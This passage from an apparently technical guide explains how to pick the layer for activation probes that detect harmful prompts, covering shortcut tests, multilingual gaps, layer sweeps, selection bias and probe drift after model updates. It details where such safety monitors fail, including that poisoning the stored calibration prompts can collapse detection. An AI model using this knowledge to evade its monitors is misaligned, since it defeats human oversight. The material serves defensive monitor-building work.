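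Schwarz chose the original layers using AdvBench and Alpaca, and broke ties by taking the lowest layer. The chosen layers ranged from a third of the way up Llama 3.1 8B to three quarters of the way up Qwen 2.5 32B. Schwarz didn't compare all layers on the matched pairs, so it is unknown whether a better choice existed.

### Holding out whole datasets

Matched pairs take a lot of work to write. An easier way to expose shortcuts is to train the probe on all but one of several public datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 17 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails to hijack the model reading it. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as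 the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from datasets left out of training. In three other models the gap was between 8 and 17 points.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so identifying a prompt's dataset was often enough to classify it. A linear classifier on last-layer activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time.

Fomin also repeated the test at five layers of Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. The table gives the accuracy on some of the held-out datasets. The last two rows are recalculated from Fomin's figures.

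| Held-out data | Layer 19 | Layer 23 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 93.5% | 91.0% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 45.5% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 80.8% | 79.3% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| LLMail (injections in emails) | 58.4% | 56.4% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| BIPIA (injections in emails, code and tables) | 7.4% | 7.9% | 14.2% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
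| Average over all 17 | 71.6% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 82.3% | 81.8% |
| Average without BIPIA | 82.3% | 82.6% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| Average without BIPIA and LLMail | 85.3% | 85.8% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 86.6% |

Layers 27 and 31 score about ten points higher than layer 19 on the overall average, but nearly all of that lead comes from two datasets of prompt injections. Without them, the five layers are within 1.3 points of each other, and layer 19 is slightly ahead on the three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The overall average could easily mislead someone building a detector for harmful requests into monitoring a late layer.

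The advantage on BIPIA doesn't reliably hold in other models either. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, layer 50 beat the final layer on BIPIA by 17 points.

Leaving out one dataset may still be too lenient a test if a similar one remains in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

### Languages other than English

Balani and Panda's tests also covered nine other languages. They translated the prompts by machine and applied the English-trained probes without retraining, using the layer that had scored best in English on each test. Telugu, Swahili and Amharic are the languages with the least training data in this selection:

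| Language | Qwen, easy (layer 13) | Qwen, hard (layer 23) | Aya, easy (layer 3) | Aya, hard (layer 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On the hard test, the Amharic scores were barely better than guessing. From the easy test to the hard one, scores in the three low-resource languages fell by an average of 0.276 in Qwen and 0.251 in Aya. The drop for French, Spanish and Mandarin together was below 0.02 in both models.

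Bad translation could explain some of this. To check, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and measured the overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap, yet in Qwen the loss was 0.208 for Telugu and only 0.019 for Vietnamese. That is decent evidence that bad translation isn't the whole explanation, but the check can miss some translation errors. Many XSTest prompts depend on a double meaning or a figure of speech, such as making someone "explode with laughter". A word-for-word translation can lose the harmless meaning and still translate back into the original English.

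The layer changed along with the prompts, so the losses can't be attributed to the prompts alone. Results for French in Aya even improved slightly on the hard test, which might mean that layer 3 is more closely tied to English spelling than layer 20 is.

Balani and Panda were responding to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026). Aziz and colleagues found that three models refused 88% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 44% in low-resource ones. A harm direction learned from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages tested. They concluded that the models often represent harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it.

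But their harmless prompts were easy negatives, and Balani and Panda argue that such a test can't distinguish a weak representation of harm from an intact one. That argument holds even if translation errors inflated their own losses.

Aziz and colleagues also found that scores were lower overall in low-resource languages. A uniform drop doesn't change the AUROC within a language, but a detector with a threshold set on English would miss more harmful prompts in those languages. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often helped considerably.

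### Assembling the test set

Suppose a first comparison on public data finds that layer 6 of a 32-layer model performs as well as layer 16. If the result is real, a truncated monitor could save more than half its compute by stopping at layer 6 instead of layer 16. Five checks would help establish whether the result is real, and the one that takes the least effort should come first.

The builder can start by training classifiers on the text alone, using the same prompts as the probes. One should use only the token count, and another only the number of times each word occurs (a bag-of-words classifier). The builder can also check how the prompts begin and end. If one of these classifiers does about as well as layer 6, the test is too easy to compare layers, and the builder can learn almost nothing from the early layer's high score. The builder should then change the prompts before looking at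 any more layers.

The next prompts to use are matched pairs, written to fit the operator's own policy on what to block. Both prompts in a pair should go into the same data split, so that the probe is never trained on one and tested on the other. If layer 6 does much worse than layer 16 on the pairs, its probe was probably relying on topic or phrasing. If both layers' scores drop by the same amount, the training data is the more likely cause. In that case, the builder should add some pairs to the training set and compare the layers again on other pairs, ideally from a different writer.

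Results should be reported separately for each held-out dataset, because an average can hide a case like BIPIA. Datasets with similar content should be held out together. If an early layer does well only when the training data includes other prompts from the same source, it has probably picked up that source's formatting.

The test should also cover the languages in the operator's traffic, with prompts that native speakers have written or at least checked. If layer 6 performs as well as other layers in English but worse than them in other languages, it may be relying on English vocabulary. The test should cover the prompt lengths in that traffic too. XSTest prompts are single sentences, and Schwarz's probes read at most the first 64 tokens, so neither study shows how well an early layer would work on several pages of text, where the choice of tokens also matters.

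Finally, the builder needs a large sample of ordinary traffic to set the threshold and count false alarms. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few. Schwarz calculates that a detector with no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of up to 1.5%. With 10,000 ordinary prompts, a threshold set to flag 1% of them flags about 100. That is enough to estimate the rate reasonably well, and the builder can read through the flagged prompts for harmful ones already in the sample. The builder can then compare how many harmful prompts from the matched pairs each layer catches at its own 1% threshold. If layer 6 needs a much higher threshold than its results on public data suggested, the builder should be able to see why by reading the prompts it flagged. For instance, many of them may be innocent questions about killing weeds or computer processes.

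## Running a layer sweep and picking a layer

A layer sweep trains the same kind of probe at every layer of a model and compares the scores. It takes little computing, because one pass of a prompt through the model yields its activations at all layers. Storing one token's activations from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for each of 450 prompts takes about 118 MB (59 million numbers at two bytes each). In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) chose a layer in the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B in less than four minutes. Picking a layer from the scores is harder, because several layers usually do about equally well.

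### The procedure

1. Wrap each prompt in the model's chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The serving model will process that text too, and it can change between releases. Llama 3.1's template adds a default system message that Llama 3's lacked, according to Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.
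2. Fix the tokens to read, such as the last token or the average over the user's message, and keep them the same at every layer.
3. Save the activations at every layer.
4. Standardise them. For each position in the activation, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, using the training prompts only. Without this step, the few very large numbers that residual streams contain would distort the fit.
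5. Fit the same regularised logistic regression at each layer.
6. Score each probe on groups of prompts, such as whole datasets, that it wasn't trained on. Each group needs both harmful and harmless prompts.
7. Choose a layer, then test it once on prompts that played no part in the choice.

In pseudocode:

```
set aside the final test groups

for each remaining prompt:
    run the model on chat_template(prompt)
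    save the activation at the chosen tokens for layers 1..L

for layer in 1..L:
    for each remaining group g:
        train = all remaining groups except g
        mean, sd = statistics of train at this layer
        probe = fit_logistic(standardise(train, mean, sd), C)
        score[layer, g] = evaluate(probe, standardise(g, mean, sd))

choose a layer from score
refit the probe there and set its threshold on new harmless prompts
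evaluate once on the final test groups
```

### Why the probe needs regularisation

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and an offset. Requiring a particular score on each of 450 training prompts gives 450 equations in 4,097 unknowns, which almost always have a solution. A probe can therefore almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they were assigned at random, so training accuracy is useless for comparing layers. Plain logistic regression also has no single best solution here, because doubling the weights and offset of a perfect separator always lowers the training loss.

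Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights. In the usual form, L2, the fit minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses on the training prompts)

where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. A direction along which the two classes are far apart can separate them with small weights, while one that separates them by coincidence usually needs large weights. The penalty therefore steers the fit towards the first kind.

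The default regularization penalty can be far too weak. Shire and Kim trained harmful-prompt probes on 3,200 prompts and tried eight values of C, from 0.0001 to 1, at every second layer. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. The best value was 0.001 or 0.003 for every model, while the default in scikit-learn is 1. The builder should try the same values at every layer. Otherwise, a layer may score best only because its penalty happened to suit it.

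### Scoring the chosen layer on new prompts

The best layer's score in a sweep is too high on average, because choosing the highest score favors layers whose measurement error happened to be positive. Suppose all 32 layers of a model had a true AUROC of 0.95, and each measured score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 32 would score about 0.971 on average. In practice, every layer processes the same prompts, so the errors are partly shared and the bias is usually smaller.

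Picking the layer on the test data biases the reported score upward. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this bias for probes at 12 layers per model and found that it raised average accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The bias was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models of brain-wave recordings. There it averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine of those cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output but did worse than the output once the researchers chose the layer on separate data.

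A confidence interval around the best layer's score doesn't correct for having chosen that layer because it scored highest. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, computed intervals for each layer from 10,000 resamplings of its data and warns that they don't account for this selection.

If prompts are scarce, the builder can hold out a different group for testing in each round. Tsatsos split XSTest into eight groups and, in each of eight rounds, chose a layer using seven groups and tested it on the eighth. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, even though any two rounds shared six of the seven groups used to choose the layer. The most likely reason is that many layers were nearly tied, which a single sweep with one peak would have hidden.

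### Rules for picking the layer

The simplest rule is to pick the layer with the highest AUROC. AUROC is less noisy than a detection rate at a strict threshold because it uses every prompt, but it is less informative about false alarms.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used this rule and broke ties by taking the earliest layer. They probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and high-stakes situations. None of these targets is harmful requests, though the high-stakes probes classify user prompts, as a harmful-input detector does. They scored all 32 layers by five-fold cross-validation, keeping matched examples in the same fold, and picked layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes.

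They then tested five types of probe at each chosen layer. The table shows the type that ranked the new data best:

| Target | Layer | New data | AUROC, familiar data | AUROC, new data | Detection at 1% false positives, familiar data | Detection at 1% false positives, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 20 | real conversations | 0.993 | 0.774 | 86.2% | 5.1% |
| Sycophancy | 19 | arithmetic claims | 0.976 | 0.879 | 86.2% | 20.0% |
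| Deception | 12 | role-play | 1.000 | 0.706 | too few negatives | 7.8% |

On a second deception test, which kept the format of the training data, the best probe still reached 0.992. The results don't show whether the choice of layer caused the drops elsewhere, because Bajwa and Poesio tested only the chosen layers on new data. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had scored at least 0.996 in the sweep, so the sweep gave little basis for choosing among them. Testing all ten on a new dataset would have taken little extra work and could have shown whether layer 12 was a good choice.

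Another rule is to pick the earliest layer whose score is within the error of the best layer's score. This rule suits a truncated monitor better than a probe on the serving model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) used a similar rule to decide how many adjacent layers to read, choosing the smallest number whose confidence interval overlapped that of the best. This test is lenient because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. A better test is to resample the prompts many times, compute the difference between the two layers' scores each time, and check whether the middle 95% of the differences include zero.

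Any rule that selects a layer using familiar data can pick one that is much too early. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B for two of the detectors. At those layers, the detectors separated lies from honest answers only weakly or hardly better than chance on most tests. The researchers instead used layers 22 and 36, which did much better on some tests and worse on others.

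An operator who has set a false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, could choose the layer that detects the most harmful prompts at that rate. However, a few unusual harmless prompts can change the ranking of the layers.

Ermellino and colleagues proposed choosing the layer with the greatest geometric separation. Their method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the direction along which the averages of the two classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class:

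w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts, and S measures the variation within the classes. They computed this direction at each layer from 500 prompts, then chose the layer whose direction gave the highest AUROC on 100 other prompts. This is the highest-AUROC rule with a different probe. The probe needs regularisation, because S has no inverse when there are fewer prompts than dimensions.

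In every case they tested, the chosen layer was within 0.015 AUROC of the best one. That margin was often easy to meet. Based on their rounded scores for Llama 3.2 3B, about 21 of 29 positions met it on prompts about human resources policy, though only about 4 did on ToxiGen, a set of subtle hate speech. With 50 safe and 50 unsafe validation prompts, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03, twice the margin.

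Ermellino and colleagues also tried to test whether a probe's direction is causal. They subtracted a multiple of the direction from the activations of unsafe prompts, and the same probe then classified nearly all of the prompts as safe. But subtracting a probe's own direction always lowers its score, so this result isn't evidence that the model uses the direction.

The last option is to skip the sweep and read activations at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. This avoids selection bias, but the best fraction varies with the model and the target. In Shire and Kim's sweeps, the chosen layer was 64% of the way up Qwen2.5-7B but only 38% to 44% of the way up the other five base models. Bajwa and Poesio's layers for a single model ranged from 38% to 63%, depending on the target. A fixed fraction can serve as a first guess, but a sweep takes so little work that there is rarely a reason to skip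 it.

### How many prompts the comparison needs

If a detector has a false positive rate of p, the probability that it flags none of n harmless prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So if a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 false alarms a day on a million harmless prompts a day.

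Setting a threshold has a similar problem, because only the highest-scoring harmless prompts determine it. If k of them are above the threshold, the random error in the rate is roughly 1/√k of its value:

| Harmless prompts | Flagged at 1% | Error in the rate | Flagged at 0.1% | Error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 58% | fewer than 1 | not measurable |
| 3,000 | 30 | 18% | 3 | 58% |
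| 30,000 | 300 | 6% | 30 | 18% |

Choosing a layer by its detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate takes tens of thousands of harmless prompts. Bajwa and Poesio left out the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate wherever they had fewer than 100 negative examples.

A few hundred harmful prompts are enough to estimate the detection rate. If the measured rate is 75%, its standard error is 3.1 percentage points with 200 prompts and 1.9 points with 500.

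The number of training prompts needed depends on the task and the model. On ToxiGen, Ermellino and colleagues' probe for Llama 3.2 3B reached an F1 of 0.736 with 200 training prompts, 0.756 with 500 and 0.766 with 10,000. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that separating true statements from nearly identical false ones took more data, especially in small models. A probe that reads all layers needed about 240 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance on the 72-billion-parameter model, and 8,200 on the half-billion-parameter model. Small monitor models may therefore need more training data than large serving models. Repeating the sweep with half the prompts is a simple way to check whether the layer ranking has settled.

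### A worked choice

Suppose a builder sweeps six layers of a 32-layer model, using 500 harmful and 3,000 harmless validation prompts from familiar sources. The builder also scores the probes on a dataset absent from the training data. The numbers are invented:

| Layer | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | AUROC on the held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.952 | 48% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.968 | 61% | 0.86 |
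| 14 | 0.975 | 70% | **0.91** |
| 18 | **0.979** | 72% | 0.90 |
| 22 | 0.977 | **76%** | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.970 | 66% | 0.83 |

Resampling the prompts gives the error on the difference between two layers' scores. Suppose this error is about ±0.005 for AUROC, ±5 percentage points for detection rate, and ±0.02 for held-out AUROC.

On AUROC, layers 14, 18 and 22 are within 0.005 of each other, and the other three are clearly worse. Layer 22's detection rate is 4 points higher than layer 18's, which could be chance, and 6 points higher than layer 14's, which probably isn't. On the held-out dataset, layer 22 is 0.03 to 0.04 behind the other two, which is more than the margin of error. This rules out layer 22, because live traffic will differ from the training sources, so the held-out result should count for more than a lead on familiar prompts.

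None of the three measures separates layers 14 and 18. If the monitor reads activations from the serving model, a deeper layer adds no compute, so the builder can take layer 18, which is slightly ahead on two of the three measures. For a truncated model, layer 14 is the better choice because it uses 22% less compute than layer 18 (14/18 = 0.78). If there are enough harmless prompts from the new source, it is also worth comparing the two layers' detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate on the held-out dataset, since Bajwa and Poesio's detection rates collapsed on new data while AUROC fell much less.

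The builder has now used the held-out dataset to choose a layer, so the final test data has to come from another source. If the test result is disappointing and the builder goes back to try layer 14, that data has also influenced the choice of layer, and the builder needs a new test set.

### Mistakes between the sweep and the deployed detector

A common mistake is to read the layer next to the intended one. The Hugging Face library that many researchers use to run open models returns 33 sets of activations for a 32-layer model, because the first set holds the token embeddings. Tsatsos drops that set and counts layers from 0, so Tsatsos's "layer 12" is the output of the thirteenth layer, while *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) counts from 1. Tsatsos also points out that in Llama and Qwen2 models, only the last set has been through a final normalisation step, so it isn't directly comparable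 with the others.

A probe attached to the wrong layer produces no error message, since all layers have the same width. To catch the mistake, the builder can run a few fixed prompts through both the training code and the serving code and check that the activations match to within rounding error.

That check will also reveal a difference in numerical precision. Operators often serve quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models at 16-bit precision and applied them to quantised versions. The median AUROC fell by only 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the method, and by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. AUROC doesn't show whether the threshold still holds, so the threshold should come from activations at the precision used in serving. Changing the hardware seems to matter less. When Shire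 and Kim ran the same weights on two types of graphics processor, the activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its original value.

Another mistake is to choose the layer with one type of probe and deploy another. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers using a mass-mean probe on activations averaged over tokens. This probe scores an activation along the line between the two class averages. They also used those layers for logistic regression, last-token and attention probes, which they acknowledge introduces a mild bias. The bias may have mattered most for sycophancy, where last-token probes did best even though the layer was chosen using averaged activations.

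A builder can use a quick probe to shortlist layers, then train the type of probe intended for deployment at each shortlisted layer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) also selected layers in two stages, but varied the random starting point instead of the probe type. It used one run to shortlist about four layers and seven new runs to choose among them. Even then, 9 of 12 models scored lower on a separate test than during selection.

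### After a model update

Probes often have to work on a newer version of the model than the one they were trained on. Shire and Kim took 16 public updates, kept each probe and its threshold (set for a 1% false positive rate) fixed, and measured that rate before and after each update. They tested some updates on two datasets, which gave 18 comparisons. The rate at least doubled in ten of them and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, the change from Mistral-7B's base version to its chat version, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in any comparison, so an operator who checked only AUROC would have missed the shifts in false positive rate.

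The opposite failure occurred with a newer release of Mistral's chat model. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its former value, but the detection rate also dropped, from 74% to 37%.

Some kinds of model update seem to change harmfulness directions more than others. Maruyama and Pace tracked these directions through 39 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. At each checkpoint, they computed the direction by subtracting the average layer 15 activation for everyday instructions from the average for harmful prompts. The direction changed gradually during most of pretraining, then sharply between the base model and the first version trained on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Later post-training steps changed it little.

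Directions from the first 1,000 or 10,000 training steps worked throughout pretraining but did much worse after post-training. Those from about step 80,000 on also worked on the post-trained models. However, the test was easy, since AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. It fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 after a language model reworded the prompts to avoid familiar vocabulary. Maruyama and Pace call the work exploratory.

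Two other results fit the same pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probes that detect whether an OLMo model represents its situation as a test. The probe directions from three post-training stages of the 7-billion-parameter model were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72. In Shire and Kim's data, supervised fine-tuning of the older OLMo 2 multiplied the false positive rate by 5.9, while each of the next two steps raised it by 5% to 6%. Part of the first increase may come from the chat template, which they introduced at the same step.

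None of these studies repeated the sweep to see whether the best layer changed. Maruyama and Pace chose layer 15 on the final model and used it for every checkpoint, so their results show only that the direction at that layer changed.

Fine-tuning by the operator can also make a fixed probe less accurate. Across four kinds of monitor, Duan found that it lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. For the harmfulness probes, the median loss after fine-tuning or quantisation was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in detection at a 1% false positive rate. Tsatsos and Shire and Kim found much smaller losses in AUROC after larger updates. Duan's probes used only the last token, while theirs averaged over several, which may explain some of the difference.

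The quickest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold. With 1,000 such prompts, Shire and Kim brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, on average, without any new labels. The stored set needs protection from tampering, because when they replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the threshold rose so much that the detector caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

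If the labelled prompts are still available, the builder should also repeat the sweep. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that retraining on the new model takes little compute and usually works better than transferring an old probe. If the old layer's score is still within the error of the best layer's, the builder can keep that layer and replace only the probe and its threshold.

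## What published comparisons found at early, middle and late layers

Researchers disagree about the best depth for a harm detector. They have chosen layers from about a third of the way up the model to the very top, and one 2024 study could separate malicious prompts from normal ones after only a few layers. For harmful prompts, the middle third is the safest first guess, but it works poorly for some models.

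The table below compares the main studies, including two not discussed earlier. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained classifiers at every layer to tell malicious prompts from normal ones. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that checks a model's reply for harmful content while the model is still writing it.

The first group of rows covers text from a user, and the second covers the model's reply or next action. These are different targets because a model can respond harmlessly to a harmful prompt.

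| Study | Model | Target | Tokens read | Layer | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *User's text* | | | | | | |
| Zhou and colleagues | ten chat models, 7B to 70B | normal, malicious or jailbreak prompt | last | sixth (none chosen) | 8–19% | 97.1–99.8% accuracy |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | high-stakes conversation | all, weighted | 31 of 80 | 39% | AUROC 0.916; 43% detected at 1% false positives |
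| Bajwa and Poesio | Llama-3.1-8B | high-stakes prompt | average (in the sweep) | 20 of 32 | 63% | AUROC 0.774 on new data |
| Balani and Panda | Aya-Expanse-8B | unsafe prompt, hard negatives | last | 20 of 32 | 63% | AUROC 0.998 |
| Balani and Panda | Qwen2.5-7B | unsafe prompt, hard negatives | last | 23 of 28 | 82% | AUROC 0.997 |
| *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* | four models, 0.6B to 4B | self-harm post | last | last or next to last | 96–100% | AUROC 0.70–0.82 and 0.92–0.97 (two datasets) |
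| *Model's reply or next action* | | | | | | |
| Garg and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | harmful reply | last of the reply | 14 of 32 | 44% | 84.0% accuracy |
| Garg and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | harmful reply | last of the reply | 20 of 36 | 56% | 83.4% accuracy |
| Garg and colleagues | InternLM3-8B | harmful reply | last of the reply | 34 of 48 | 71% | 86.2% accuracy |
| *PRISM* | Qwen3.5-9B | upcoming unsafe tool call | last of the input | 18 of 32 | 59% | 96.9% balanced accuracy |
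| *PRISM* | Ministral-3-8B | upcoming unsafe tool call | last of the input | 21 of 34 | 65% | 85.3% balanced accuracy |
| *PRISM* | Llama-3.1-8B | upcoming unsafe tool call | last of the input | 26 of 32 | 84% | 73.7% balanced accuracy |

*PRISM* counts layers from 0, so its layer 18 is the nineteenth of 32, and the depths in the table account for this. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe cases caught and the share of safe cases passed, so random guessing scores 50%. The tests differ so much in difficulty that a higher score in one row does not show that its layer is better.

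### Early layers

Zhou and colleagues make the best case for early layers. They took malicious prompts from three public datasets, including AdvBench, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the normal ones. At every layer they trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on the last token's activation. Accuracy was close to chance on the embeddings, approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within a few more layers. The classifiers did about as well on base models, which have had no safety training, as on chat models. They concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining and apply them in early layers.

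They also tried a harder version with a third class, jailbreak prompts made by three attack methods. By the sixth layer, the linear classifier sorted at least 97% of the prompts correctly in all ten models.

A chat template ends every prompt with the same token, whose embedding is identical whatever the prompt says, so any classifier has to guess at the embedding layer. In the three-way test, the linear classifier scored exactly 31.3% there on all ten models, as it would if it gave every prompt the same label. The researchers took the chance-level score as a sign that the classifiers weren't overfitting, but it would occur either way. The first layer's attention then copies information from the prompt's words into the last token. The jump in accuracy could therefore come from vocabulary alone, or from differences in style between the malicious datasets and the text from GPT-4 and Claude.

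Later work has reproduced the high early scores but weakened the conclusion drawn from them. Wang and colleagues' first-layer probes did nearly as well as deeper ones on familiar sources, but all the probes failed on new sources. Maruyama and Pace attribute their AUROC of about 0.9 near the start of training to a few telling words, which have distinct representations even in a randomly initialised model. Such a model can't have learned any ethical concepts, so a score this high isn't evidence of them.

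*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a harder test of probes with a different target, hostile instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The researchers compared each attack with a matching clean version, in applications the probes hadn't seen in training. Probes on the earliest layers transferred worst. Balani and Panda's results fit this, since Aya's best layer moved from layer 3 to layer 20 on their harder prompts.

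In Qwen3.5, one of the six models in the prompt-injection study, the best layers were early ones, though not the very first.

### Middle layers

McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer in Llama-3.3-70B by five-fold cross-validation on synthetic conversations, using a probe that averages over tokens. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly, but they used layer 31, based on an earlier run of the same experiment. For the final detector they switched to an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

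This detector averaged an AUROC of 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, but at a 1% false positive rate its detection rate was 43%, compared with 55% for the best language model. Because the six datasets were not used to choose the layer, the result shows that layer 31 works on new data, but not that it works better than layer 20 or 60 would. Vocabulary may partly explain the sweep's results, because a bag-of-words classifier reached 88.9% accuracy on the synthetic conversations.

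They repeated the procedure on two smaller models, trying only every fifth layer. The mean AUROC was 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B. The coarse search evidently didn't lower performance much for Gemma.

The prompt-injection study gives stronger support for the middle, because its authors chose each model's middle layer before they looked at any test data. They then checked how much better another layer would have done. In three of the six models (Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss and Gemma-4), no layer did better. The middle layer was 0.04 AUROC below the best one in two Nemotron models and 0.08 below in Qwen3.5, a large enough gap to justify a sweep over layers. Google also uses a layer halfway up the model for its Gemini probes.

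Garg and colleagues chose middle layers to detect harmful replies in two of their three models. They used balanced sets of about 3,000 to 4,000 replies per class, which makes their sweeps some of the least noisy in the table. They left out the last four layers of each model because their system needed a later layer to predict, so the sweeps don't show how well those layers detect harmful replies.

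### Late layers

The self-harm study found the latest peaks. It trained a logistic regression probe on last-token activations from social-media posts at every layer of four small models. AUROC increased with depth, and the last or next-to-last layer was best in every model. The paper reports peaks at 93% to 97% of the depth, which appears to be the last layer's position when layers are counted from 0. That position is 15/16, or 94%, in the 16-layer model and 33/34, or 97%, in the 34-layer model.

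This result may not apply to harmful prompts, because a post about the writer's own distress isn't a request to a model, and the largest of the four models has only 4 billion parameters. The fitting method may also have made the last layers look better than they are. The researchers used the same penalty at every layer without standardising the activations, which usually grow with depth. Larger activations need smaller weights, so the penalty would have been weaker at late layers. Garg and colleagues fitted their probes in the same way and still found middle layers best in two models, so the weaker penalty can't fully explain the result.

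Layer 27 was the better choice for a logistic regression probe, but layer 14 would be slightly better for a simpler detector that scores inputs by their position along the line between the two class averages. The self-harm researchers also measured how far apart the classes lie along this line. On one dataset, the separation in Llama 3.2-3B peaked at layer 14 of 28, at 2.20 standard deviations, compared with 2.08 at layer 27. By the formula from Tsatsos, the simpler detector would have an AUROC of about 0.94 at layer 14 and 0.93 at layer 27. The logistic regression probe reached 0.97 at layer 27.

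*PRISM* chose a late layer for Llama-3.1-8B, but the probe was weak. It predicts from the last token of the input whether the model is about to propose an unsafe tool call. Its ordinary accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 67.5% for always predicting an unsafe call.

The choice of layer for Qwen3.5-9B is even less certain, because only two of its 2,560 validation responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family of scenarios. The balanced accuracy of 96.9% means the probe caught both and passed about 94% of the safe responses. Missing one of the two would have lowered that score by about 25 points. *PRISM* warns that this makes the selection unreliable.

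Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, also predicted behaviour, in this case whether a jailbreak would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the last prompt token in five models. Accuracy rose slightly with layer depth. But on attack methods left out of training, mean accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing, so the small gain from using a later layer wouldn't have made the detector reliable on new attacks.

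Lad and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly prepare the next token. If so, late layers should suit these behavioural targets. Probes on late layers can also detect harmful input reasonably well, as Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet and Balani and Panda's on Qwen2.5-7B show.

### Plateaus, peaks and valleys

Most of the published curves look more like plateaus than sharp peaks, which makes the exact layer matter much less. Garg and colleagues chose layers for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then repeated the sweeps with three random seeds and longer replies. On both of their datasets, the chosen layer stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the best one. McKenzie and colleagues' curve declines slowly after layer 30, so reading a layer slightly too deep lowers accuracy only a little.

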